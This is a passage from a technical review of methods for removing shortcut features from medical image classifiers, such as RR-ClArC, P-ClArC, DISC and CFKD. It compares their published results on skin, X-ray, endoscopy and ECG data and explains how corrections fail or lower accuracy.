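The penalty can also apply to a single diagnosis. An X-ray model that reports both pneumothorax and chest tubes should ignore tubes when diagnosing pneumothorax but still use them to report that a tube is present. P-ClArC and A-ClArC can't make this distinction because they change activations that all the outputs share. Dreyer and colleagues tested this on everyday photographs by teaching networks to ignore a timestamp when recognizing tench, a kind of fish. A-ClArC reduced accuracy on classes related to timestamps, such as digital clocks, while RR-ClArC preserved it.

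This option is riskier when the classifier must choose one type of lesion. Such a model converts all its scores into probabilities together, so if a ruler still lowers the mole score, the probability of melanoma will rise even if the melanoma score stays the same. Penalizing all the diagnoses is safer in this case.

### Choosing λ and the layer

Dreyer and colleagues tried values of λ from 50 to 10¹² and chose the best using images set aside for this purpose (a validation set). For the hand X-rays, the best value was 10⁸ for VGG16 and 5 × 10¹¹ for EfficientNet-B0, so a value that works for one network may not work for another.

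As λ rose, accuracy on images with the artifact improved up to a point and then fell. Beyond that point, heat maps for the skin and hand images highlighted regions that made no sense. At very high values, each additional epoch made the model worse.

The validation set should include images with the artifact pasted into every class, because ordinary images from the training hospital would favor a λ that is too small.

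The team computed the CAV at the last convolutional layer, where they expected the network to separate concepts best, but they call the best choice of layer an open question. An earlier layer leaves more of the network free to adapt, but the artifact may be harder to represent there. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* found that the best layer for A-ClArC depended on the artifact's complexity. A simple jigsaw pattern was easiest to unlearn at the input, while mannequin heads were easiest to unlearn at a late layer.

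### The original medical results

Dreyer and colleagues tested RR-ClArC on two medical datasets with inserted artifacts. They brightened some of the hand X-rays from one age group, as in the earlier comparison of CAVs. They also hid a text message in 8% to 12.5% of the melanoma images from ISIC 2019 by altering the last two or three bits of each pixel value, which is barely visible. They fine-tuned every model, including the uncorrected one, for ten epochs. Each table cell gives percent accuracy on clean images, followed by accuracy with the artifact in every image.

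| Artifact and network | Uncorrected | RRR | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, VGG16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Brightness, ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 74.5 / 47.9 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| Brightness, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 78.4 / 49.6 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| Hidden message, VGG16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
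| Hidden message, ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| Hidden message, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |

RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with the artifact in all six rows, although its lead over P-ClArC in the first row is well within the margin of error. It lowered accuracy on clean images by 0 to 5.5 points. RRR did little against brightness because its mask has to cover the whole image, so it also penalizes sensitivity to the bones.

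The correction was far from complete in some networks. VGG16 was still 17 points less accurate with the hidden message than without it, even though the average size of its sensitivity along the CAV had fallen to about a thirtieth of its original value. The message obscures almost none of the picture, so most of the accuracy gap is probably residual bias.

The mismatch probably has two causes. First, the gradient describes the effect of a tiny step along the CAV, whereas a real artifact moves the activations some distance, and the head may respond further along. Second, a single CAV represents an average. In VGG16, the pattern-CAVs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the artifact's average effect on the activations, but they matched its effect on individual images less closely.

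RR-ClArC adds little computing time. On the skin images, one epoch of VGG16 took 113 seconds with RR-ClArC and 110 without it, and the whole correction took about 19 minutes on one graphics card. RRR took about 13 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning for EfficientNet-B0 on the same images.

A model with several shortcuts can be retrained to remove them one after another. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues corrected a VGG16 skin model for ink, then band-aids, then rulers, using RRR with masks made from CAVs. They kept the earlier penalties in place so that the model would not relearn one artifact while unlearning the next. The share of relevance on rulers fell from 24.2% to 8.5% and on band-aids from 45.5% to 15.7%, while accuracy on the original test set changed little (80.1% to 79.9%). Accuracy on images with a pasted artifact rose by only 0.6 to 3.1 points.

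### Rewriting the decision with named concepts

RR-ClArC leaves the rest of the head's reasoning hidden. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, replaced the head with a layer that a dermatologist can read:

1. Fit a CAV for each of 12 clinical signs and five artifacts, using 70 images with the concept and 70 without.
2. Project each image's activations onto the CAVs. This turns the activations into 17 concept scores, such as one for dark corners.
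3. Train a new layer that predicts melanoma or benign from these scores and expresses its decisions as logical rules.
4. Let a person mark the concepts that the model should ignore, such as rulers. During training, a penalty like the one in RR-ClArC reduces the prediction's sensitivity to the marked scores. One instruction covers the whole dataset.

They tested the method on ConfDerm, a collection of 3,576 real skin images divided into five sets. In each set, every training image of one class had a certain artifact. In the dark-border set, for example, all the benign training images had dark borders, but none of the benign test images did. The table gives overall accuracy in percent. Both classes were equally common, so guessing gives 50%.

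| Artifact and class | Original network | Concept layer, no instruction | Concept layer, told to ignore the artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.9 | 59.4 | 83.2 |
| Dark borders, benign | 72.1 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Rulers, benign | 77.9 | 77.9 | 80.4 |
| Hair, benign | 64.3 | 64.3 | 74.9 |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.6 | 60.4 | 62.2 |

For dark corners, the share of melanomas the model detected rose from 23.5% to 85.0%. The gain for hair was also substantial, but the gain for rulers was smaller than the variation between training runs. Yan and colleagues suggest that air pockets are not an important shortcut, but that doesn't explain why accuracy in the air-pocket set stayed close to 60%. The CAV for air pockets may have been poor.

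The correction worked without the logical rules. For dark corners, an ordinary two-layer network trained with the same penalty reached 83.1%. Editing the concept layer directly instead of training with the penalty gave only 55% to 57%, worse than no correction, which supports retraining. The rules let a person see which concepts the model uses.

Yan and colleagues also trained a model to ignore the concept "dark skin". Its AUROC on the darkest skin types rose from 0.579 to 0.600, a change not much larger than the variation between runs.

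### Mixing concept images into training

The methods above require someone to identify the artifact. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) proposed DISC, a method that selects the concepts automatically. It starts with a bank of 224 everyday concepts, such as "stripes", and 200 pictures of each from an image generator. It fits a CAV to each concept, then looks for concepts whose usefulness varies across parts of the training data. A real sign of melanoma should be useful everywhere, whereas a ruler is useful only where rulers tend to appear with melanoma.

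To measure this, DISC groups similar images within each class and combines the groups into several subsets that contain every class. For each subset *j*, it computes $M_j$, the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the weights of the last layer. This indicates how training on that subset alone would change the weights. The sensitivity of concept *i* is

$$S_i = \text{Var}_j\big[(\mathbf{v}_i \cdot M_j^\top)_y\big]$$

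where *y* is the class most strongly associated with the concept. DISC then blends pictures of high-scoring concepts into training images of the other classes, without changing their labels. If stripes go with melanoma, some benign lesions receive faint stripes. This has the same aim as A-ClArC, but DISC changes the pixels and uses the CAVs only to decide what to add. It repeats both steps throughout training, so it is a longer process than fine-tuning a head.

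Wu and colleagues tested DISC on versions of the ISIC skin images that exaggerate the link between melanoma and seven artifacts. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.364, so the model ranked benign lesions above melanomas more often than not. The best existing method reached 0.455, and DISC reached 0.551. DISC apparently undid much of the harm from the shortcuts, but the model was still little better than guessing.

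The concepts with the highest total sensitivity were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained". The bank had no concept for rulers, and "stripes" seems to have taken its place. This is convenient but risky, because dermatologists also treat irregular dots and streaks as signs of melanoma. Adding dots and stripes to benign lesions could teach the model to ignore those signs.

Repeating the search during training was important. When Wu and colleagues measured the sensitivities only once, the results on skin images were worse than with randomly chosen concepts. Reliance on the most sensitive concepts fell, but reliance on others could grow.

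### What each method needs

| Method | What it trains | Images with diagnoses | Concept labels or examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ClArC | The head | Yes | Artifact present or absent |
| RR-ClArC | The head | Yes, plus validation images for choosing λ | Artifact present or absent |
| Concept layer (Yan and colleagues) | A new head | Yes | Examples of each artifact and clinical sign, and a person's instruction |
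| DISC (Wu and colleagues) | The model, throughout training | Yes | A bank of generated pictures, but no artifact labels |

All four methods require access to the network's weights or activations, so they can't correct a product that returns only a diagnosis. Unlike P-ClArC, they also need images with known diagnoses. A hospital without the original training images could fine-tune on its own images, but the head might then learn a shortcut specific to that hospital. Developers should keep a copy of the old weights in case the correction goes wrong, because retraining changes the weights instead of inserting a step that can be deleted.

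### How fine-tuning fails

If the CAV is wrong, the penalty may have no effect. In the ruler example, the ruler classifier's weights point along (1, −1). The head's sensitivity in that direction is proportional to *w*₁ − *w*₂, which is already zero when both weights are 1. RR-ClArC would therefore leave the head unchanged, and a ruler would still add 2 to the melanoma score.

If a CAV mixes the artifact with a real sign, the head learns to ignore both. Pahde and colleagues warn that a skin model may represent the colors of a lesion together with natural variation in skin tone. Such mixing does more harm when λ is larger.

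Unlike a fixed head, a fine-tuned head can also learn to use any trace of the artifact that lies outside the direction the penalty blocks. The training images still contain the shortcut, so using it still reduces the classification loss.

Retraining is hardest when an artifact appears in nearly every image of a class. Dreyer and colleagues fitted each CAV within the affected class, comparing melanomas with and without the hidden message. This keeps the diagnosis constant but requires enough images of both kinds. If nearly every melanoma had the artifact, the clean images would have to come mostly from benign lesions. The CAV would then include much of the difference between melanoma and benign lesions, and the penalty would train the model not to use signs of the disease. The artifacts in these medical tests affected at most 20% of a class, whereas 80% of pneumothorax cases in ChestX-ray14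 have a chest tube.

Wu and colleagues note that if a shortcut always accompanies a class, no method can identify the shortcut from the training data alone. Yet Yan and colleagues corrected a model for dark corners when every melanoma in its training set had them. This was possible because a person named the artifact and the examples of clinical signs came from a separate dataset. For chest tubes, the equivalent examples would be X-rays of untreated pneumothoraces and of patients who have a tube for some other reason.

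## How much of the shortcut remains after correction?

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues measured how much bias remained after correction with RRR, RR-ClArC, P-ClArC and reactive P-ClArC. They tested the corrections only on the four artifacts they had inserted (the black circle, the timestamp, the extra brightness and the constant ECG signal), not on the real rulers, band-aids and pacemakers they had also found.

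### Four measures and what each can miss

The first two measures are accuracy on the clean test set and on the biased one. False alarms on the two sets can also be compared. In the ResNet50 skin model, the circle raised the share of non-melanoma lesions that the model classified as melanoma from 2% to 85%.

Overall accuracy can change little even when the effect on one diagnosis is large. When every trace had the inserted signal, the ECG network's accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, but its false positive rate for a thickened left ventricle rose from 0% to 43%. The network reports on 23 conditions, and the small drop is about what one would expect if the accuracy score averages over all of them.

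A clean test set lacks only the inserted artifact. The skin photographs still contained real rulers and band-aids, so some of a model's accuracy on the clean set may come from other shortcuts. Equal scores on the two sets also don't prove that the model ignores the artifact, since the artifact could make some correct answers wrong and an equal number of wrong answers correct.

The third measure is the share of pixel relevance inside the artifact's outline, so it can't be used for brightness, which has no outline. A good value is also hard to define, because a model may assign some relevance to a region without the artifact changing its prediction. The measure also favors RRR, whose penalty applies to the same outlined region.

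The fourth is ΔTCAV, which runs from 0 (no consistent effect) to 0.5. It is partly circular when the developer corrects a model with a CAV and then tests it with the same CAV. Suppose that adding the artifact moves an image's activations by **δ** = α**v** + **r**, where **v** is the CAV and **r** is the part of the movement perpendicular to it. For a small movement, the score for diagnosis *k* changes by about

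$$\nabla h_k \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta} = \alpha\,\nabla h_k \cdot \mathbf{v} + \nabla h_k \cdot \mathbf{r}$$

RR-ClArC penalizes the sensitivity in the first term, and ΔTCAV is computed from the sign of that sensitivity. Neither accounts for the second term, so if the CAV misses part of the artifact's effect, the correction leaves that part in place and the test doesn't detect it.

The same test would be pointless for P-ClArC, because the projection always makes the sensitivity along the CAV zero. No image would then have a positive sensitivity, so the formula would give the worst possible ΔTCAV, 0.5. Pahde and colleagues report values between 0.05 and 0.30 for P-ClArC, so they probably measured the sensitivity of the head alone, after the projection. P-ClArC doesn't change the head, which would still respond to movement along the CAV if the projection let any through.

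A better test would use **δ**, the change measured between paired images with and without the artifact, because **δ** includes both terms. A CAV fitted to images not used in the correction would also help, but less, because it might miss the same part of the effect.

### Results for ResNet50

Pahde and colleagues give these results for ResNet50. They also fine-tuned the uncorrected model, but without a penalty, and used the true outlines for RRR.

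| Dataset and correction | Clean accuracy | Biased accuracy | Relevance on artifact | ΔTCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skin, black circle** | | | | |
| Uncorrected | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| P-ClArC | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| **Endoscopy, timestamp** | | | | |
| Uncorrected | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
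| RRR | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| P-ClArC | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| **Chest X-ray, brightness** | | | | |
| Uncorrected | 0.81 | 0.44 | – | 0.33 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.82 | 0.79 | – | 0.00 |
| P-ClArC | 0.72 | 0.76 | – | 0.30 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 0.81 | 0.76 | – | 0.30 |

RR-ClArC removed most of the shortcut in all three models. On the skin dataset, the circle lowered the uncorrected model's accuracy by 59 points. After RR-ClArC, accuracy with the circle was 11 points below the uncorrected model's accuracy without it, so about a fifth of the loss remained. RR-ClArC left 3% of the loss for the timestamp and 5% for brightness. P-ClArC left 47% on the skin dataset and 14% on each of the other two.

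P-ClArC lost 14 points of accuracy on clean endoscopy images and 9 on clean chest X-rays, so it is hard to accept the paper's conclusion that all the corrections kept clean accuracy high. The reactive version of P-ClArC avoided these losses and did as well on the biased images.

After ordinary P-ClArC, the endoscopy model was more accurate with a timestamp (0.92) than without one (0.83). The chest X-ray model had a smaller gap in the same direction. The artifact therefore still affected both models' answers, but it now raised their accuracy.

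The last two measures predicted biased accuracy poorly. On chest X-rays, P-ClArC raised biased accuracy from 0.44 to 0.76, while ΔTCAV fell only from 0.33 to 0.30. On endoscopy images, P-ClArC left about half as much relevance on the timestamp as RR-ClArC did (0.18 against 0.34), but RR-ClArC had the higher biased accuracy.

### Results for other networks

The ranking changes with the network. The next table covers VGG16 and a vision transformer, and each cell lists clean accuracy, then biased accuracy.

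| Network and correction | Skin, black circle | Endoscopy, timestamp | Chest X-ray, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, uncorrected | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.97 / 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.53 |
| VGG16, RRR | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.97 / 0.96 | – |
| VGG16, RR-ClArC | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.83 / 0.82 |
| VGG16, P-ClArC | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.78 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| VGG16, reactive P-ClArC | 0.84 / 0.59 | 0.97 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 0.78 |
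| Transformer, uncorrected | 0.81 / 0.27 | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.80 / 0.25 |
| Transformer, RRR | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.92 / 0.54 | – |
| Transformer, RR-ClArC | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.80 / 0.31 |
| Transformer, P-ClArC | 0.81 / 0.30 | 0.93 / 0.43 | 0.80 / 0.32 |
| Transformer, reactive P-ClArC | 0.81 / 0.30 | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.80 / 0.32 |

On VGG16, RRR did best on the black circle and matched RR-ClArC on the timestamp. On ResNet50, with the same images and masks, RRR was the weakest correction for both artifacts. Pahde and colleagues attribute P-ClArC's poor result on the VGG16 skin model to its fixed head.

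The concept-vector corrections hardly worked on the transformer. They raised biased accuracy by at most 7 points, and all three models were still far less accurate with the artifact than without it.

These transformer results are also the clearest evidence that testing a correction with the same CAV used to make it is circular. For the transformer, Pahde and colleagues reported the sensitivity along the CAV instead of ΔTCAV. RR-ClArC reduced it to 0.00 from 1.47 on skin images, 0.45 on endoscopy images and 0.38 on chest X-rays. By that measure the correction was perfect, but biased accuracy on endoscopy images stayed at 0.42. A stronger penalty would probably not have helped, since there was almost no sensitivity left to penalize. The artifact must have affected the diagnosis in some other way, such as through other directions.

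P-ClArC did best on the ECG network. It cut the false positive rate on traces with the inserted signal from 43% to 2%, compared with 9% for RR-ClArC and 32% for RRR. However, ΔTCAV rose from 0.06 to 0.10, which would suggest that the correction had made things slightly worse. Accuracy on clean traces stayed at 0.96, but it is averaged over 23 conditions and would barely change even if the network had stopped detecting a thickened ventricle.

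### A comparison with scarce data

Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC and RR-ClArC under harder conditions, with few images and a very strong shortcut. They compared them with three methods that use no concept vector:

- **Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO)** divides the training images into groups by diagnosis and shortcut, and gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst.
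- **Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR)** retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equally many images from every group.
- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** edits training images until the model changes its answer, asks an expert whether the true class has changed, and adds the images where it has not to the training set with their original labels.

Bender was the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, so this is not a fully independent test of that method.

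Two of the datasets are medical. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases. Delzer and Bender took images from two hospitals whose slides differ in color, one pinker and one more purple, and arranged the data so that the hospital predicted the diagnosis. The other dataset, Follicles, has 1,507 images of ovarian follicles to classify as primordial or growing. The correct criterion is the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, and the model can use size instead. This shortcut is a real biological difference rather than an artifact or something the researchers inserted, since follicles grow as they mature.

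For every dataset except Follicles, the team used 800 training and 200 validation images in each of two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut agrees with the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, it appears in half the images of one class and only 2% of the other. Each rare combination therefore has 8 training and 2 validation images.

Ordinary validation did not reveal the problem. On the symmetric version of Camelyon17, the uncorrected ResNet-18 classified 99% of the validation images correctly, but only 55.3% of the images in a test set with equal numbers from all four groups.

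The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, then the accuracy in the worst group, both in percent. The corrections that need shortcut labels used the true labels. The datasets below the medical ones are Squares (artificial images with background brightness as the shortcut), Smiling (faces with a watermark that is darker in one class) and Blond (hair color, with gender as the shortcut).

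| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
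| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
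| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that CFKD was the most consistent method, with RR-ClArC second, and that these two and P-ClArC generally beat Group DRO and DFR. That is a fair summary of all nine rows, but the three medical rows support it much less. Averaged over the medical rows, the five corrections score between 75.9% (DFR) and 79.3% (CFKD), up from 67.7% without correction. For the worst group, CFKD averages 50%, the lowest of the five, while Group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC average 63% to 65%. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, neither CFKD nor RR-ClArC improved the average.

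Three rows are too few to rank the methods, especially as two come from the same dataset. The Follicles test set is also small, with about 150 images. The rarest group probably has about a dozen, so one image in that group can change the average by two points.

The design of the comparison helped some methods and hurt others. DFR works best with images the model has not seen, but here it had to reuse training images. The uncorrected models usually classified these perfectly, so DFR had almost no errors to learn from. The exception was Follicles, where the uncorrected model had 81.6% accuracy on the 93 images per group, and DFR came second. CFKD had an advantage because its "expert" was another network, trained on balanced data that the other methods never received. P-ClArC also benefited because the team fine-tuned the head after the projection, so its results are weak evidence of how well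 projection works alone.

### When labels and validation images are scarce

That comparison used true shortcut labels, which are often unavailable in practice. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated it with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by their heat maps. They got usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions, and a person generally had to draw the groups by hand on a map because automatic grouping almost never worked. On Camelyon17, SpRAy picked out a black bar that crosses a few of the images instead of the color difference between the hospitals.

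With these labels, RR-ClArC's average accuracy on Follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is worse than no correction. P-ClArC's rose from 76.6% to 78.3%, though better labels can't be the reason. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, DFR, Group DRO and P-ClArC raised average accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 6 points using true labels.

Much of this instability comes from choosing between models. RR-ClArC requires choosing a layer, CAV type, penalty strength and other settings, and the team kept the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. With two images in a rare group, the accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 percentage points. If a developer tries hundreds of versions, some will get both images right by luck.

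On Follicles, the team chose a P-ClArC model that used SVM weights and scored 76.6% on the test images. The same model with a pattern-CAV would have scored 81.1%. For the symmetric version of Smiling, the RR-ClArC model chosen with SpRAy labels scored 57.0%, but another of the top 20 candidates did about as well as the best model with true labels. So in both cases a good correction was available, but the team did not find it using the validation images. Group DRO and DFR have few settings to choose, which probably made their results steadier.

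CFKD needs no shortcut labels, but it takes a lot of expert time. The team generated four edited versions of every training and validation image, or about 4,000 edited images for a dataset of 1,000. A stand-in network judged them in the experiments, but in practice a pathologist would have to judge each one. When CFKD failed on Camelyon17, Delzer and Bender couldn't find the cause, partly because they couldn't tell whether the edited tissue looked right.

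### Editing the images instead

Other groups correct models with edited images instead of concept vectors. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add a chosen finding, such as fluid around the lung, to a real chest X-ray while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy. Two radiology readers judged 745 of 800 edited images realistic. For the six findings the team went on to use, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of cases. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, so the realism figure may be too high.

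The shortcut in this study is the presence of another disease. Models that predict many findings at once can learn that sick patients tend to have several findings. Adding one finding to a normal X-ray raised four existing models' predictions for unrelated findings. In Ark+, a large pretrained model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

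Cooke and colleagues then trained a model on real X-rays from the NIH collection together with edited ones. In internal tests, its AUROC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a model trained only on the real images. In external tests, it was 1% to 11% higher for five of the six findings. Most of the unwanted responses disappeared, but the new model still predicted pneumonia too often when an X-ray had an added lung mass. The correction also partly replaced one false rule with its opposite, as the model tended to underpredict other findings when one was present. This probably happened because each edited image was meant to show a single new finding.

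These results can't be ranked against those for CAVs, because Cooke and colleagues didn't add or remove tubes, text or other artifacts. Their generator also has its own shortcuts. It often enlarged the heart when it was meant to produce a different finding. This happened in 35% to 50% of images for most findings and in 92% for fluid in the lungs, where an enlarged heart is medically plausible.

Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024), in *MaskMedPaint*, tested image editing on a real artifact, the rulers in skin photographs. Their method leaves the lesion unchanged and repaints everything around it in the style of images from the place where the model will be used. They trained a classifier on images in which rulers appeared with melanoma and tested it on images in which that association did not hold. The method raised accuracy from 0.146 to 0.344, about a third of the way to the 0.742 reached by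 a reference classifier trained on a broader set of images. Blacking out everything except the lesion did at least as well, at 0.385.

The repainting was unreliable. According to a separate ruler detector, it removed rulers from only 46.9% of the malignant images and added them to only 39.3% of the benign ones. As a result, many of the images that Jin and colleagues added to the training set still followed the old link between rulers and malignancy.

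### Do inserted artifacts stand in for real ones?

The great advantage of inserted artifacts is that they provide matched pairs of images, which real artifacts seldom do. (The inked moles that Winkler and colleagues photographed are an exception.)

However, inserted artifacts are probably easier to correct than real ones. An inserted timestamp looks nearly the same in every image, so one direction may represent it fairly well, whereas rulers differ in color, size and position. This variation may matter less than it seems, since CAVs in the detection tests picked out real band-aids as reliably as inserted brightness. A more serious problem is that researchers insert artifacts into randomly chosen images of a class, whereas real chest tubes go to patients whose collapsed lung needed treatment. A CAV for tubes is therefore likely to include some signs of the disease and its treatment.

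The same procedure usually inserts the artifact into both the training and test images. A correction fitted to one style of timestamp may fail on another, and these tests wouldn't detect that failure. Inserting an artifact into only one class also creates an unusually strong shortcut, which leaves more room for improvement. With inserted artifacts, RR-ClArC raised biased accuracy by 34 to 48 points on ResNet50. In the ConfDerm tests on real skin artifacts, where Yan and colleagues used a similar penalty, accuracy rose by 2 to 22 points. The comparison is loose because the networks and images differed, but it suggests that results for inserted artifacts are best treated as optimistic.

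When an artifact is easy to paste into images, doing so is still the best available way to choose a correction, because it gives a balanced validation set of any size. A hospital can then check the final model on whatever real examples it has. Pasting doesn't work well for a chest tube, which has to follow a plausible path through the body, or for a difference between hospitals that nobody can fully describe. These cases require real images of the rare combinations. Measuring accuracy in one such group to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 images. With 20 images, the margin of error is about 22 points, and a developer could easily mistake a failed correction for a successful one.

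## Why can removing a shortcut lower diagnostic accuracy?

Several of the corrections described so far lowered accuracy on images without the artifact. A correction can lower accuracy in three ways. It may remove accuracy that the model had gained from the shortcut, it may damage real diagnostic features, or it may overshoot, giving patients with the artifact scores that are too low for their disease. Developers need to know which has happened, because losing accuracy that came from the shortcut may be acceptable, while damage and overshooting require a better correction.

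### Lost credit

Using a shortcut can raise a model's score on a test set from the training hospital. One pneumothorax classifier in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* had an AUROC of 0.81 overall, 0.85 on images with chest tubes and 0.77 on images without them. If a collapsed lung is equally easy to see in both groups apart from the tube, removing only the tube's influence would lower the overall AUROC to 0.77, even though the model would still be as good at detecting a collapsed lung from the lung itself.

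The coding agent in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* built a model with this kind of trade-off without using concept vectors. A clinician asked for a pneumothorax detector that did not depend on tubes. The agent balanced the training images across the four combinations of tube and diagnosis, and trained the network to make tubes hard to detect from its activations. On images without tubes, this model had a higher AUROC than one built without these steps in all five test collections. The AUROC was 0.963 instead of 0.873 in one public collection, and 0.898 instead of 0.701 at a hospital in Nagoya, Japan.

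At its default threshold, the new model detected 68% of pneumothoraces in images without a tube and 55% in images with one. This is a good trade for emergency triage, where patients do not have tubes yet. The lower figure for treated patients may not be due only to the model no longer raising the score when a tube is present. A treated lung has often partly re-expanded, which makes the remaining collapse harder to see.

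A shortcut can also stand in for real information that the training images lack. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this with a small example, given here in medical terms. Let the severity of a disease be $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are two real signs, and let the artifact be $s = z_1 + z_2$, because doctors respond to both signs. The only training image has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$.

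The smallest-weight model that fits this image predicts $2z_1$ without access to *s*, ignoring the second sign, but predicts $z_1 + s$ with access to it, which equals $2z_1 + z_2$. The model that uses the artifact is therefore more accurate for patients with the second sign. Real training sets have many more images, but they still barely cover many of the directions in a large network.

Khani and Liang prove that removing a shortcut can lower accuracy even when the shortcut and the label are independent in the training set. They also show that removing one shortcut can increase a retrained model's reliance on others, so a skin model corrected for rulers is worth retesting for reliance on ink and band-aids.

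### Damage to real features

The direction that a correction removes can also carry evidence of disease, either because the network represents the shortcut and the disease in overlapping directions or because of the images used to fit the concept vector.

Chest tubes show how much the choice of images can matter. Suppose that a tube shifts the activations by **u** and that pneumothorax shifts them by **m**. Let π₁ be the share of patients with a tube who have pneumothorax, let π₀ be the share among patients without a tube, and let β = π₁ − π₀. The difference between the mean activations with and without a tube is then

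$$\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{u} + \beta\,\mathbf{m}$$

He and colleagues used CANDID-PTX, a collection of X-rays from Dunedin. In it, 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one showed pneumothorax, so β is 0.88 − 0.11 = 0.77. A "tube" vector fitted to all these images therefore includes 77% of the disease's own effect on the activations.

Fitting the vector to pairs of images with and without a pasted artifact removes this term, but the artifact may cover something important. Bareeva and colleagues noticed that the green box they added to pictures of birds could hide the beak, so the difference between the two images also included the missing beak. They averaged over many pairs to reduce the problem. Averaging would help less if the artifact always covered the same feature, as a ruler laid across the edge of a lesion might.

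Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, try to separate the two directions while fitting them. Their method, JSE, fits one logistic regression to the unwanted concept and another to the task, and requires their weights to be perpendicular:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}_c,\,\mathbf{w}_y}\; L_{\text{concept}}(\mathbf{w}_c) + L_{\text{task}}(\mathbf{w}_y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{w}_c \cdot \mathbf{w}_y = 0$$

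JSE repeats this to find further directions. It removes a direction only if that direction predicts the concept better than chance and better than it predicts the task. INLP, the older method that projects out one classifier after another, lacks the second check. In a test on artificial data, INLP went on to remove a direction that was more informative about the task than about the concept.

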